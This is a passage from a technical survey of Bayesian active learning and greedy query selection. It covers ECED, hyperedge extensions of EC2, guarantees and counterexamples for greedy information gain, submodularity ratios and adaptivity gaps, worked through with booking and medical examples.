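- A reliable question that identifies the first cause removes the full 0.24 with probability 0.2 and only 0.08 otherwise, for an average of 0.112.

The rule therefore selects the coin toss. It counts the toss as removing three quarters of the weight, just as EC2 did for the departure time, but the result of the toss rules nothing out.

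Their algorithm, ECED (equivalence-class edge discounting), corrects this by dividing the probability of the answer under each cause by the probability of the most likely answer under that cause. The ratio is 1 if the cause predicted the answer, so a link weakens only when at least one of the two causes it joins predicted a different answer. ECED also subtracts an offset so that a question unrelated to the cause always scores zero. The coin toss now scores 0, and the reliable question still scores 0.112.

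For yes-or-no questions whose error rates do not depend on the cause, Chen and colleagues prove that ECED reaches an expected error below δ after a number of questions of order

(k / c) × (log(kn/δ) × log(n/δ))².

Here n is the number of causes and c is the smallest value of (1 − 2ε)² for any question, the same quantity that determines how many repetitions are needed. The optimal policy in the comparison needs k questions in the worst case, but it has to meet a stricter error limit than δ. The theorem shows that the number of questions grows only slowly with n, but the bound is too large to be useful for planning a questionnaire. With k = 10, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the squared logarithms alone come to more than 14,000.

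ECED did much better than this in simulations. In a preference-learning task with 20 classes, where a simulated person compared pairs of items, ECED made fewer errors than information gain, the value of information and the uncorrected link rule. When the answers had almost no noise, it reached zero error after about 12 comparisons.

### Decisions that overlap

EC2 assumes that each hypothesis has exactly one suitable decision, but often there are several. Suppose an 8 o'clock train suits passengers A and B, a 9 o'clock train suits B and C, and a 10 o'clock train suits A and C. If the assistant does not know which passenger it is serving, it never needs to tell any two of them apart, because some train suits both. EC2 would therefore draw no links and stop immediately, even though no train suits all three.

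Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, replace links with hyperedges, which can join more than two hypotheses. They first merge hypotheses that have the same set of acceptable decisions. They then draw a hyperedge around every group of k hypotheses that share no acceptable decision, where a group can include the same hypothesis more than once. Each hyperedge's weight is the product of its members' probabilities. In the example, k is 3 and there is one hyperedge, around A, B and C. Ruling out any one of the three cuts it, and the assistant can then book a train that suits the other two.

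Javdani and colleagues' bound is k ln(1/p_min) + 1, which equals the original EC2 bound when decisions do not overlap and k is 2. This bound relies on the same withdrawn theorem. The method also meets Al-Thani and colleagues' conditions, which give a bound of 4(1 + k ln(1/p_min)). More overlap can raise k, which weakens the guarantee and increases the computation, since the number of possible groups grows exponentially with k. The method suits tasks that tolerate some uncertainty, such as finding any film in the right genre or having a robot locate a button by touch precisely enough to press it.

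### Classes of neural networks

A neural network has too many possible settings to list as hypotheses. In *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing*, Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2021) instead draw random pairs of networks from an approximate posterior. Their method, Batch-BALanCe, links two networks if their predictions on a set of unlabelled examples differ by more than a threshold. It scores a possible query by how much the answer would weaken these links, using the same ratios as ECED.

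The threshold is proportional to the network's current error rate. Early on, the method selects queries that separate very different networks, and as the error falls, it begins to select queries that separate similar ones. Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid a weakness of information gain, which can select queries that distinguish only slightly different networks when all the sampled networks are far from the best ones.

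Retraining a large network after every answer takes a lot of computation, so the method selects queries in batches. It builds small batches greedily and large ones by clustering the candidates. The bounds for EC2 and ECED do not apply to this method, because the links come from a random sample and change whenever the threshold does.

### Telling apart theories of risky choice

Golovin and colleagues tested EffECXtive on a question from economics, namely how people choose between gambles. They compared four theories:

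- People maximize the expected payoff.
- People follow prospect theory, which gives losses more weight than gains and distorts probabilities.
- People weigh the mean, variance and skewness of the payoffs.
- People have constant relative risk aversion, so that extra money matters less to them the more they have.

Each query offered a person two lotteries, and the answer was the one the person preferred. In each lottery, the person could win $10, win nothing or lose $10, and the probabilities varied between lotteries.

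The first tests used simulated people whose errors followed the logistic model. With fixed parameters for each theory and 1,000 simulated people, EffECXtive identified the correct theory significantly more often than information gain, which beat choosing queries at random. Uncertainty sampling, which asks the question whose answer is hardest to predict, did significantly worse than random choice, as did generalized binary search and the value of information.

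In a second test, each parameter could take three values. This gave 58 hypotheses, grouped by theory into four classes because the aim was to identify the theory, not its parameters. EffECXtive and information gain both beat random choice over 500 simulated people, but information gain was now slightly better. Golovin and colleagues suggest that the wider range of parameters made some theories hard to tell apart and violated some of the assumptions behind EffECXtive.

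They then asked each of 11 volunteers 30 queries chosen by EffECXtive, and each volunteer received the outcome of one of their chosen lotteries, picked at random. The system classified seven people as maximizing expected payoff, two as following prospect theory, and one as following each of the other two theories. Nobody knew which theory was true of any volunteer, so these results do not measure accuracy. Golovin and colleagues say that they would need a larger sample to judge the theories.

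Chen and colleagues repeated the simulation in 2016 with six theories and about 16,000 possible queries. Over 1,000 trials, ECED performed about as well as the uncorrected link rule, so the correction that mattered in the preference-learning task made little difference here. Uncertainty sampling was again much worse because it selected queries to identify the exact parameters, which in this data were a poor guide to which theory was correct.

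## What greedy information gain guarantees

*A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) recounts that in the 1950s Dennis Lindley proposed always running the experiment with the largest expected information gain, until the total gain reaches a set amount. With reliable yes-or-no answers and equal costs, this rule selects the same questions as generalized binary search and has the same guarantees.

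For noisy answers, mutual information is submodular over sets of questions fixed in advance if the answers are independent given the hypothesis, but this does not hold along a path of answers, as the rail query with the surcharge showed.

### Sets of questions fixed in advance

Let θ be the unknown hypothesis and X_A the answers to a set of queries A. Suppose the answers are independent given θ, so that for someone who knew the person's tastes, one mistake would be no clue to another. Adding a query e to the set then raises the mutual information between answers and hypothesis by

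H(X_e | X_A) − H(X_e | θ).

The first term is the average uncertainty about the new answer once the answers in A are known, and it never rises as A grows. The second term is the noise in the new answer, which does not depend on A because the answers are independent given θ. The difference therefore never rises as A grows, so mutual information is submodular. It is also monotone, because an extra answer never adds uncertainty about θ on average.

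The theorem of Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher then applies. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) shows that a greedily chosen set provides at least 1 − 1/e times as much information as the best set of the same size.

The property can fail without independence, as in the couple's booking, where Tom's taste is informative only once the assistant knows Priya's. Chen and colleagues describe a medical version, in which test results may be independent given the patient's condition but not given the best treatment. EC2 was designed for this kind of problem.

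### Following one path of answers

Suppose a patient has a disease with probability 0.01, and one test would settle whether they have it. The test's expected information gain is only 0.08 bits, because the doctor is already almost sure of the result. A screening test is also available, and it is right 99% of the time whether or not the patient has the disease. A positive screening result raises the probability of disease to one half, because false positives are as likely as true positives.

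| Screening result | Probability of this result | Value of the decisive test afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2% | 1 bit |
| Negative | 98% | 0.0015 bits |
| Average | – | 0.02 bits |

Screening reduces the decisive test's value on average, from 0.08 to 0.02 bits, as submodularity over sets requires. But a positive screening result raises that value to 1 bit, which violates adaptive submodularity. The two tests are independent given the disease, so conditional independence does not guarantee adaptive submodularity.

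A fixed set includes the decisive test whatever the screening shows, so only the test's average value across patients matters, while a policy can save the test for the 2% of patients who screen positive. The proof of the fixed-budget theorem limits how much the best policy can add by assuming that no question becomes more valuable on any path. That assumption is false here because the decisive test becomes more valuable after a positive screen.

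### How much greedy choice can lose

Cuong, Lee and Ye proved in *Near-optimal Adaptive Pool-based Active Learning with General Loss* that greedy information gain has no constant-factor guarantee. In their setting, each hypothesis is a complete list of answers, so the information gain of a question is the entropy of its answer, and the greedy policy is the maximum-entropy criterion. For any fraction α > 0, there is a problem where this policy obtains less than α of the information that the best policy obtains with the same number of questions.

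The construction includes distractors, which are high-entropy questions whose answers give no information about anything else. Another question, the identifier, has lower entropy, but its answer reveals which further questions are worth asking. The greedy policy uses its whole budget on distractors.

The same thing can happen with yes-or-no questions. Suppose an assistant can ask a person 1,000 questions from the following list:

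- whether the person belongs to each of 1,000 clubs, where each membership has probability 1%;
- what the person thinks about 1,000 matters in each club, where members are equally likely to say yes or no and everyone else says no;
- 1,000 unrelated questions, each with a 1.1% chance of a yes.

Answers are independent except for the link between membership and opinions. At the start, an unrelated question yields 0.087 bits, a membership question 0.081 and an opinion question 0.045. The greedy policy asks the 1,000 unrelated questions and learns 87 bits. Another policy asks about memberships until it finds one, which takes about 100 questions, then uses the rest of its budget to ask about that club's opinions, which yield 1 bit each. It learns about 900 bits. The ratio between the two totals grows without limit as budgets get larger and memberships get rarer.

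No question provides more than 0.087 bits at the start, so no fixed set of 1,000 questions can provide more than 87 bits. The greedy policy therefore matches the best fixed set but obtains only a tenth of the information that the better policy does. It also removes more than 99.9999% of the prior probability on average, so it is almost optimal under the objective of generalized binary search.

### Two alternatives to maximum entropy

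Cuong and colleagues compared maximum entropy with two other criteria. The maximum Gibbs error criterion picks the question for which a guess drawn at random from the current answer probabilities is most likely to be wrong. The least confidence criterion picks the question whose most likely answer has the lowest probability. The three agree when every question has two possible answers, but may differ when there are more:

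| Probabilities of the answers | Entropy | Gibbs error | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 1.44 bits | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.70, and thirty answers at 0.01 each | 2.35 bits | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Maximum entropy selects the question in the last row, Gibbs error the one in the middle row and least confidence the even split.

Gibbs error equals the expected share of the version space that the answer removes, so maximizing it is the greedy rule for the removed probability and has that rule's guarantee of 1 − 1/e. Least confidence achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible removal in the worst case. The proof uses the least that each question could add, whatever the answer, and shows that the greedy choice always closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. It does not rely on adaptive submodularity.

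Both guarantees concern removed probability, so neither limits the loss of information in the club example. With yes-or-no answers, all three criteria would select the same 1,000 unrelated questions.

### When every path is equally informative

Information gain does have a guarantee for policies if the answers cannot change how informative later questions are. Suppose a person rates options on a numerical scale, and each rating is a weighted sum of the option's attributes plus Gaussian noise. With a Gaussian prior on the weights, the remaining uncertainty depends on which options the person has rated, but not on the ratings. Adapting to the answers therefore gains nothing, and submodularity over sets is enough for the guarantee.

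Seeger (2009), in *On the Submodularity of Linear Experimental Design*, notes that information gain is submodular in these linear-Gaussian models, so the greedy policy gets the factor of 1 − 1/e. *Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* (2012) gives conditions under which greedy choice is exactly optimal in such a model, and examples in which it is not. A comparison between two options does not fit the model, because its answer is a choice rather than a number with Gaussian noise.

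### When any split is available

Greedy choice can also be exactly optimal when the system can split the posterior in any way. Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman proved this in 2012 for a noisy game of twenty questions, in which the player tries to find a number on a line by asking whether it lies in a chosen set. The set can be any finite union of intervals.

Suppose each answer is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. Write h(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probabilities p and 1 − p. A question's information gain is the entropy of the noisy answer minus h(ε). A yes-or-no answer has at most 1 bit of entropy, so no question can ever provide more than

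1 − h(ε)

bits. A question reaches this limit when the chosen set contains exactly half the posterior probability. If the posterior is continuous, such a set always exists, so the greedy policy gains the maximum at every step. A less informative question now could not make a later one better, because every later question already reaches the limit. At an error rate of 27%, ten questions can therefore provide at most 1.6 bits.

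This argument fails when the questions must come from a fixed list. In the earlier rail example with unequal priors, the bundle question split the probability in half but left only uneven splits for later. Optimality also refers only to entropy. Two tiny intervals at opposite ends of the line have 1 bit more entropy than one of them alone, but a guess between them could be far from the truth.

In 2017, Pallone, Frazier and Henderson proved a similar result for choice-based preference queries, where the system can construct the options it offers. With linear utilities, the system can gradually turn the difference between two options until it points the opposite way, as in Nowak's analysis. The probability of "yes" goes from some value q to 1 − q and must pass through one half, so an exactly even split exists for any continuous posterior. The limit of 1 − h(ε) still applies, provided every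 comparison has the same error rate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make more errors when two options are close, so two even splits can provide different amounts of information.

*Probabilistic Group Testing under Sum Observations* (2014) shows that greedy selection still has a guarantee when k objects are hidden and each answer is the number of them in the chosen set. On average, the greedy policy gains at least as much information per question as the entropy of the number of heads in k fair coin tosses. For two objects, this is 1.5 bits, and the maximum for a question with three possible answers is about 1.58 bits.

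### When the splits are roughly even

Most systems have a fixed list of questions, but it may always contain a reasonably even split. Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization*, assume that, until the policy finishes, some question has a probability of "yes" within s of one half. With reliable answers, the greedy policy then gains at least h(1/2 + s) bits from each question. Since there are only H(θ) bits to learn, it needs at most

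H(θ) / h(1/2 + s)

questions on average. No policy can average fewer than H(θ), so the greedy policy is within a factor of 1/h(1/2 + s) of the best. The factor is 1.17 for s = 0.22, and only 2.13 for s = 0.4, where the worst splits are 90 to 10. Chattopadhyay and colleagues constructed problems where the greedy policy needs exactly as many questions as the bound allows.

The bound was tested on two identification games, one with 200 bird species and 312 yes-or-no questions, and the other with 50 kinds of animal and 85 questions. In the bird data, the majority answer for each species replaced conflicting annotations.

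| | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Largest distance s from an even split | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Entropy | 7.64 bits | 5.64 bits |
| Average number of greedy questions | 7.70 | 5.73 |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues' bound | 8.93 | 6.17 |
| Dasgupta's bound, with the entropy in place of the optimum | 161.86 | 88.31 |

The new bound is much tighter because it uses a fact about the available questions that Dasgupta's theorem does not assume. However, Chattopadhyay and colleagues had to run the greedy policy to measure s, and they give no way to find it in advance.

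If each answer has an independent probability ε of being wrong, the bound becomes

H(θ) / (h(1/2 + s) − h(ε)),

where s now refers to the noisy answers. Errors pull the probabilities of these answers towards one half. If the correct answers in the bird game still split within 0.22 of one half and the error rate were 27%, s would be about 0.10 and the bound about 59 questions.

The bound can cover confidence only up to 87% here, though. Once one species has a probability above 72%, no question can split the posterior that evenly, so the assumption fails. One more answer can raise a probability of 72% to at most 87%.

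### Persistent noise

Chen, Hassani, Karbasi and Krause instead studied how much information the greedy policy obtains from a given number of questions when errors persist. In *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015), they proved that the policy is near-optimal for certain problems in which the answers are independent given the target. The guarantee depends on a separability parameter that describes the noise. They also gave examples in which this parameter is too small and the greedy policy fails to select informative questions.

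The result therefore does not give a general 1 − 1/e bound. The rule can still do well outside the conditions of the proof. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) reports good results on many real datasets from greedily choosing which feature of a case to observe next.

### A recent claim of 1 − 1/e

The value of a question can rise along a path, so a paper that relies on diminishing gains has to assume them or prove them for its own model. *Active Fine-Tuning of Multi-Task Policies* (2024) explicitly assumes that the largest available information gain never increases from one round to the next. This assumption fails in the rare disease example, where a positive screening result raises the largest gain from 0.08 bits to 1 bit.

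Kamata, Munro and Homma (2026), in *B3-Seg*, claim a proof. Their system selects an object in a three-dimensional scene made of many small translucent blobs. It repeatedly picks a camera view, uses an image model to outline the object in that view, and updates its belief about which blobs belong to the object. For each blob, it keeps a count a of evidence that the blob belongs and a count b of evidence that it does not, both starting at 1. The counts define a Beta distribution with mean a/(a + b).

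Outlining the object in every candidate view would take too long, so the system estimates each view's information gain. It assumes that new evidence about each blob will split between the counts a and b in their current proportion, which keeps the mean the same and narrows the distribution. Kamata and colleagues argue that the estimated gain is never negative and shrinks as evidence accumulates. They conclude that it is adaptive submodular, and that by Golovin and Krause's theorem greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best policy's expected information.

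The entropy does fall when the counts grow and the mean stays fixed, but the estimated gain does not always shrink. The Beta entropy formula gives the following values for a view that adds one unit of evidence about a blob:

| Counts a and b so far | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.07 bits |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.11 bits |
| 3 and 1 | 0.05 bits |
| 3 and 3 | 0.09 bits |

The first row uses the system's own initial counts. From there to the second row, the gain rises even though the mean stays at one half. From the third row to the fourth, a view contradicts the earlier evidence and moves the mean from 3/4 to 1/2. The proof does not cover changes of this kind, although adaptive submodularity has to hold after every possible set of answers.

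The estimate also differs from the theorem's expected marginal benefit, which averages the gain over the possible answers. For example, if a view will place a blob with counts of 1 and 1 either wholly inside or wholly outside the outline, the true expected gain is 0.28 bits, four times the estimate. The theorem therefore does not support the claimed bound.

The system still performed well in tests. Kamata and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the estimated and measured gains of the selected views. On one benchmark, the average overlap between the selected region and the true object was 84.5%, compared with 69.6% for a baseline that used the same image model but picked views at random. These results suggest that the selection rule works well on typical scenes, but they do not show how close it comes to the best policy.

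## Objectives that are only nearly submodular

Greedy selection often does well on objectives that are not submodular. The submodularity ratio measures how close an objective comes to having diminishing returns, and the greedy guarantee weakens gradually as this ratio falls from 1 to 0.

### The submodularity ratio

*Submodular meets Spectral* (Das and Kempe, 2011) introduced the ratio to study which few variables best predict another one by linear regression. Suppose a railway company wants to predict how strongly each passenger prefers mornings from their ratings of a morning train and an evening train. The two ratings have a correlation of 0.9, because some passengers rate everything highly. The preference for mornings has a correlation of 0.2 with the morning rating and −0.2 with the evening rating. Either rating alone explains 4% of the variance in the preference, but together they explain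 80%, because the difference between them cancels out the passenger's tendency to rate everything highly.

The ratio compares the items' separate gains with their joint gain:

γ = min Σ [f(L ∪ {e}) − f(L)] / [f(L ∪ S) − f(L)].

Here L is a set of items already chosen, S is a set of at most k further items, and the sum runs over the items e in S. The minimum is over all such pairs L and S. For the two ratings, γ is (0.04 + 0.04)/0.80 = 0.1. If f is submodular, the separate gains add up to at least the joint gain, and γ is 1.

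The guarantee follows from a small change to the proof for submodular functions. That proof shows that, for a monotone f, each greedy pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the optimum. With a ratio of γ, the separate gains of the best set's missing items may add up to only γ times the gap, so each pick closes at least γ/k of it. After k picks, the gap is at most (1 − γ/k)^k of its original size. Greedy selection therefore achieves at least

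1 − e^(−γ)

of the best possible value.

In 2017, Bian and co-authors sharpened this bound by adding a second number, the curvature α. This is the largest fraction by which an item's gain can fall as the set grows. It is 0 if gains never fall, and 1 if some item can become worthless. Their bound is

(1/α) × (1 − e^(−αγ)),

which equals the first one when α is 1 and approaches γ as α approaches 0.

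| Submodularity ratio γ | Guarantee for α = 1 | For α = 0.5 | As α approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 78.7% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 44.2% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.8% | 10% |

Low curvature helps most when the ratio is high. At γ = 0.1, it makes almost no difference.

### Two comparisons that help each other

The total variance of a person's unknown weights is a natural objective for preference learning, but its reduction is not submodular. Suppose a passenger's utility has one weight for scenery, with a prior variance of 4, and another for travel time, with a prior variance of 1. The assistant can ask three comparisons:

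- X: a scenic route or a plain one that is three hours faster, where the scenery differs by one unit;
- Y: two journeys with the same scenery, one of them three hours faster;
- Z: two equally long journeys whose scenery differs by half a unit.

To keep the calculation simple, treat each answer as a measurement of the difference in utility, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. If Σ is the current covariance matrix of the weights and x is the difference between the two options, a comparison lowers the total variance by

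|Σx|² / (1 + xᵀΣx).

| Comparisons | Fall in total variance |
|---|---|
| X | 1.79 |
| Y | 0.90 |
| Z | 2.00 |
| X and Y | 3.63 |
| X and Z | 3.08 |
| Y and Z | 2.90 |

X and Y together reduce the variance by more than the sum of their separate reductions. The answer to X depends on both the passenger's love of scenery and their dislike of long journeys, so X alone lowers the variance of the scenery weight only from 4 to 2.86. The answer to Y gives no information about scenery, but it shows how much the extra three hours matter. With both answers, the variance falls to 1.29.

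This pair gives a ratio of (1.79 + 0.90)/3.63 = 0.74, and no other choice of L and S gives a lower one. With two questions, greedy selection picks Z and then X, which achieves 85% of the best possible reduction, although the guarantee is only 52%. Z's benefit falls from 2 to 0.32 once the assistant has asked X and Y, so α is 0.84. Accounting for this curvature raises the guarantee to 55%.

The ratio can be far lower in similar problems. If the prior variance for scenery were 100 and the journeys in X and Y differed by 100 units of time, that pair would lower the ratio to 0.03.

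### The log-determinant objective

A different measure of uncertainty about the same weights avoids the problem. The determinant of Σ measures the volume of the region in which the weights probably lie. If the objective is the fall in log det Σ, a comparison gains

log(1 + xᵀΣx).

In this model, each answer can only lower the variance xᵀΣx in any direction x, so the gain never rises and the objective is submodular. But in the formula for total variance, an earlier answer can lower the denominator by a larger factor than the numerator, which makes the fraction rise.

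The information gain is half the fall in log det Σ, and Seeger showed that it is submodular in linear-Gaussian models. X provides 1.90 bits, Y provides 1.66 and the pair provides 2.94, which is less than the sum. Greedy selection now picks X and then Y, which is also the best pair for total variance. But the guarantee covers only the log-determinant, and a constant-factor guarantee on a logarithm is weak. If the best set of questions shrinks the volume by a factor of 1,000, the 63% guarantee ensures a factor of only about 79.

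*Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (Guo, Dy and colleagues, 2019) used this objective to choose which comparisons to request from an expert, such as a doctor judging which of two patients is more seriously ill. It assumed the Bradley–Terry model and approximated it by linear regression. Under this approximation, selecting the whole set in advance loses nothing. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but greedy selection has the usual guarantee of 1 − 1/e.

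A simple greedy program is slow because N patients give N(N − 1)/2 possible comparisons, and it evaluates xᵀΣx for each pair with a full matrix calculation. Guo and colleagues factor Σ as UᵀU and calculate z = Ux once for each patient. The score of a pair is then the squared distance between two of these vectors, and after each pick the program can update the scores with a few operations on single numbers. On a dataset with more than 100 million comparisons and 400 features per item, the accelerated program took less than an hour, while the simple one would have taken more than ten days.

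### A ratio for policies

A ratio that compares only sets of questions does not measure what a policy gains by adapting. In the earlier oil field example, the benefits of the wells add up, so a ratio defined over sets is 1. Yet greedy drilling yields 11, while a policy that explores yields about 91.

Fujii and Sakaue (2019), in *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, therefore replaced the set S with a policy. Let π be a policy that asks at most k questions after the partial realization ψ, let w(e) be the probability that it asks question e, and let Δ(π | ψ) be its total expected benefit. The adaptive submodularity ratio is

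γ = min Σ w(e) Δ(e | ψ) / Δ(π | ψ),

where the minimum is over all such policies and all partial realizations with at most ℓ answers. The numerator values every question at its benefit now, before π has learned anything more. The denominator values it at its benefit when π asks it. The ratio is 1 for every ℓ and k exactly when the objective is adaptive submodular.

For an adaptive monotone objective, Fujii and Sakaue prove that the greedy policy with ℓ questions achieves at least

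1 − e^(−γℓ/k)

of the value of the best policy with k questions. The proof is the one for the fixed-budget theorem, except that the limit on what the best policy can add is now 1/γ times as large.

In the oil fields, the exploring policy drills 100 wells, each with an initial expected benefit of 0.1, so the numerator is 10. The denominator is about 91, so γ is at most 0.11 and the theorem can guarantee no more than 10%. The greedy policy achieves 12%. In the couple's booking, neither Priya's taste nor Tom's is informative about the class without the other, so the ratio for information about the class is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

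In 2014, Kusner claimed that a ratio defined over sets was enough to give a guarantee for greedy selection. Fujii and Sakaue refuted this with a problem much like the oil field problem, in which one question reveals which group of other items is valuable.

### Advertisements and a chain of messages

Fujii and Sakaue found a useful lower bound on the ratio for a problem in advertising. A company shows advertisements one at a time and observes which customers each one reaches. For every customer, a random set of advertisements would work, independently of the other customers. The ratio is then at least

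(k + 1) / (2k),

so with equal budgets the greedy policy always achieves at least 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39%, of the optimum.

The bound is exact for a single customer and k advertisements, of which exactly one would work. With k = 10, each failure raises the chance that each remaining advertisement will work, from 1/10 at the start to 1 for the last. A policy that continues until one works always gains 1. It shows 5.5 advertisements on average, each with an initial benefit of 1/10, so the adaptive ratio is 0.55 and the guarantee is 42%. An earlier measure by Yong and co-authors uses the largest factor by which any benefit can rise, which is 10 here, and gives a guarantee of under 10%. The adaptive ratio gives a better bound because it weights each advertisement by the probability that the policy shows it, and the policy rarely reaches the last one.

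If customers can also influence each other, the ratio can be arbitrarily small. Suppose 10,001 people form a chain, and everyone after the first has one friend outside it. With probability 0.99, a person passes on a message from the previous person in the chain. Otherwise, they listen only to their outside friend. The company wants to reach as many people as possible, including the friends, and can see whom the message has reached.

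One policy gives the message to the first person, sees where it stops, gives it to the outside friend of the next person in the chain, and repeats this until the message reaches the end. It reaches about 10,100 people on average. After the message stops at a known point, the right friend restarts it and reaches up to about 100 more people. At the start, however, each outside friend has an expected benefit of at most 2, because their contact in the chain will probably ignore them. The numerator of the ratio is therefore at most 300, and the ratio is at most 0.03. The ratio tends to 0 as the chain grows and the breaks become suitably rarer.

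However, the greedy policy does well in this example. It starts with the first person because doing so has the largest expected benefit, and after each break it picks the friend who can restart the message, just as the other policy does. A low ratio removes the guarantee, but it does not mean the greedy policy will do badly.

### Small errors in every value

An objective can also be nearly submodular in the sense that its values are close to those of a submodular function. In 2016, Horel and Singer studied functions F for which some submodular f satisfies

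(1 − ε) f(S) ≤ F(S) ≤ (1 + ε) f(S)

for every set S. This might describe a system that estimates the value of each questionnaire with a small error. Greedy selection can fail badly even when ε is 1%.

Suppose one question is worth 50 units, 1,000 questions are worth 1 unit each, and another 1,000 are worth nothing. A set's value is the sum of its questions' values, so the best set of 1,000 questions is worth 1,049. The system underestimates the value of every set that includes a one-unit question by 1% and overestimates the value of every other set by 1%. It first picks the 50-unit question, which it values at 50.5. Adding a worthless question leaves the estimate at 50.5, but adding a one-unit question lowers it to 0.99 × 51 = 50.49. The system therefore chooses 999 worthless questions and ends with less than 5% of the best set's value.

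The problem is that the error is proportional to the total value, while each choice depends on a small difference between totals. One greedy pick can lose at most 2ε of the optimum in this way. Over k picks, a monotone f therefore keeps a guarantee of at least

1 − 1/e − 2εk.

With 1,000 questions, an error of 0.01% lowers the guarantee from 63% to 43%, and an error of 0.1% removes it. Horel and Singer proved that a constant-factor guarantee is possible when ε is below about 1/k. They also showed that any algorithm may need exponentially many evaluations of F to find a good solution once ε exceeds about 1/√n, where n is the number of items.

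### Bounding, measuring or assuming the ratio

It is easy to show that an objective's ratio is low, since any one pair of sets gives an upper limit on it. A guarantee needs a lower limit, which has to hold for every pair.

For regression, Das and Kempe proved that the ratio is at least the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix of any 2k variables. The correlation matrix of the two train ratings has a smallest eigenvalue of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which equals the ratio. But the eigenvalue does not depend on what the company wants to predict. If the company wanted to predict overall satisfaction, and both ratings had the same positive correlation with it, the ratio would be 1 and the eigenvalue would still be 0.1. In their experiments, Das and Kempe measured ratios well above the eigenvalues. Finding the smallest eigenvalue over all sets of variables is NP-hard.

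Fujii and Sakaue extended the eigenvalue bound to policies for replacing noisy sensors with accurate ones. Their proof assumes that the sensors' readings are independent, so the bound does not apply to questions about a person's tastes.

Recent papers often assume a positive ratio instead. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) selects a few attributes, such as "formal" or "concise", that describe how a user likes a language model to write. It uses pairs of responses in which the user preferred one, and greedily adds the attributes that most increase the model's log-probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Yu and colleagues prove the guarantee of 1 − e^(−γ) for a monotone objective with a positive ratio γ, but they do not report a value for γ.

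They acknowledge that attributes can interact badly, and suggest adding an attribute only if it improves the objective. This rule keeps the greedy sequence from getting worse. However, the proof also requires that adding the greedy choices to the best set not lower that set's value, and the rule does not ensure this.

With 42 attributes and a limit of three, there are only 11,480 full-sized sets, so Yu and colleagues could find the best one by exhaustive search. Greedy selection achieved between 90% and 97% of the optimum on three language models. This is direct evidence that the method works at that size, but it does not determine the ratio. Measuring the ratio would take far more work than solving the problem exactly. Even if L is limited to two attributes, the most that greedy selection can have chosen before its last step, checking every pair of sets would require the objective's value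 for all sets of up to five attributes, nearly a million in total.

*FAST* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that observes a few locations at a time to detect a change, such as the start of a wildfire, as soon as possible. The system chooses locations greedily to maximize an optimistic estimate of the evidence they would provide. The paper explicitly assumes that this estimate is monotone and that its ratio is at least γ. Under these assumptions, when false alarms have to be very rare, the detection delay is at most 1/(1 − e^(−γ)) times the best possible delay, or about 2.5 times for γ = 0.5.

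Liu and colleagues state in the proof that the form of their estimate guarantees neither monotonicity nor a positive ratio, because one of its terms can fall when the system adds a location. Choosing the best set exactly would make both assumptions unnecessary. But their test on satellite images of a 2021 California wildfire had 4,088 possible locations and allowed ten observations at a time, which gives more than 10^29 possible sets. The system detected the fire with a delay of 19 time steps, the same as a benchmark built with advance knowledge of what the change would look like.

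## Sequential questions against a fixed questionnaire

A system that picks ten queries at once, as in the wildfire search, picks them all before seeing any of their answers. The adaptivity gap measures how much a system can lose by committing to its questions in advance. For a budget of k questions, it is the expected value of the best policy divided by that of the best fixed set of k questions. For a quota, it is the expected number of questions the best fixed list needs divided by the expected number the best policy needs. The gap of a class of problems is the largest gap of any problem in the class.

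### One price among 1,024

Suppose an assistant wants to know the highest surcharge, in whole pence, that a passenger would pay for a window seat. The 1,024 possibilities from 0 to 1,023 pence are equally likely. The assistant can ask whether the passenger would pay any given amount, and the answers are reliable. Binary search starts at 512 pence and always finds the maximum in ten questions.

A questionnaire written in advance has to include all 1,023 amounts to be certain of the same result, which is about 102 times as many questions as sequential questioning needs. If it leaves out 500 pence, for example, it cannot distinguish a passenger whose maximum is 499 from one whose maximum is 500.

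The assistant could instead fix only the order of the questions and stop once the answers identify the passenger's limit. Asking about 1 penny, then 2, then 3, until the passenger refuses, takes about 512 questions on average, and no other fixed order does better. Golovin and Krause use a similar example with n possible questions to show that the gap between fixed and adaptive questioning for reaching a quota can grow as fast as n/log n, even when the objective is adaptive submodular.

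They claim the same gap for the min-sum cost, but their proof counts every question as if the objective stayed at zero until the system found the answer. That objective is not adaptive submodular, because the last question becomes more valuable as the others are answered. If the objective is the removed probability, the min-sum gap in the surcharge example is only between three and four.

The gap for a fixed budget also depends heavily on the objective. With ten questions, the best fixed set spreads the amounts evenly and leaves about 93 possibilities, while binary search leaves one. If the objective is the probability removed, the fixed set achieves 91% and binary search 99.9%, a ratio of only 1.1. If the objective is information, the fixed set provides 3.5 bits and binary search 10, a ratio of 2.9.

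### When answers are independent

Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009), in *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, proved that the gap for a fixed budget is exactly e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, if the items' states are independent and the objective is monotone and submodular. The best fixed set therefore achieves at least 63% of the best policy's value.

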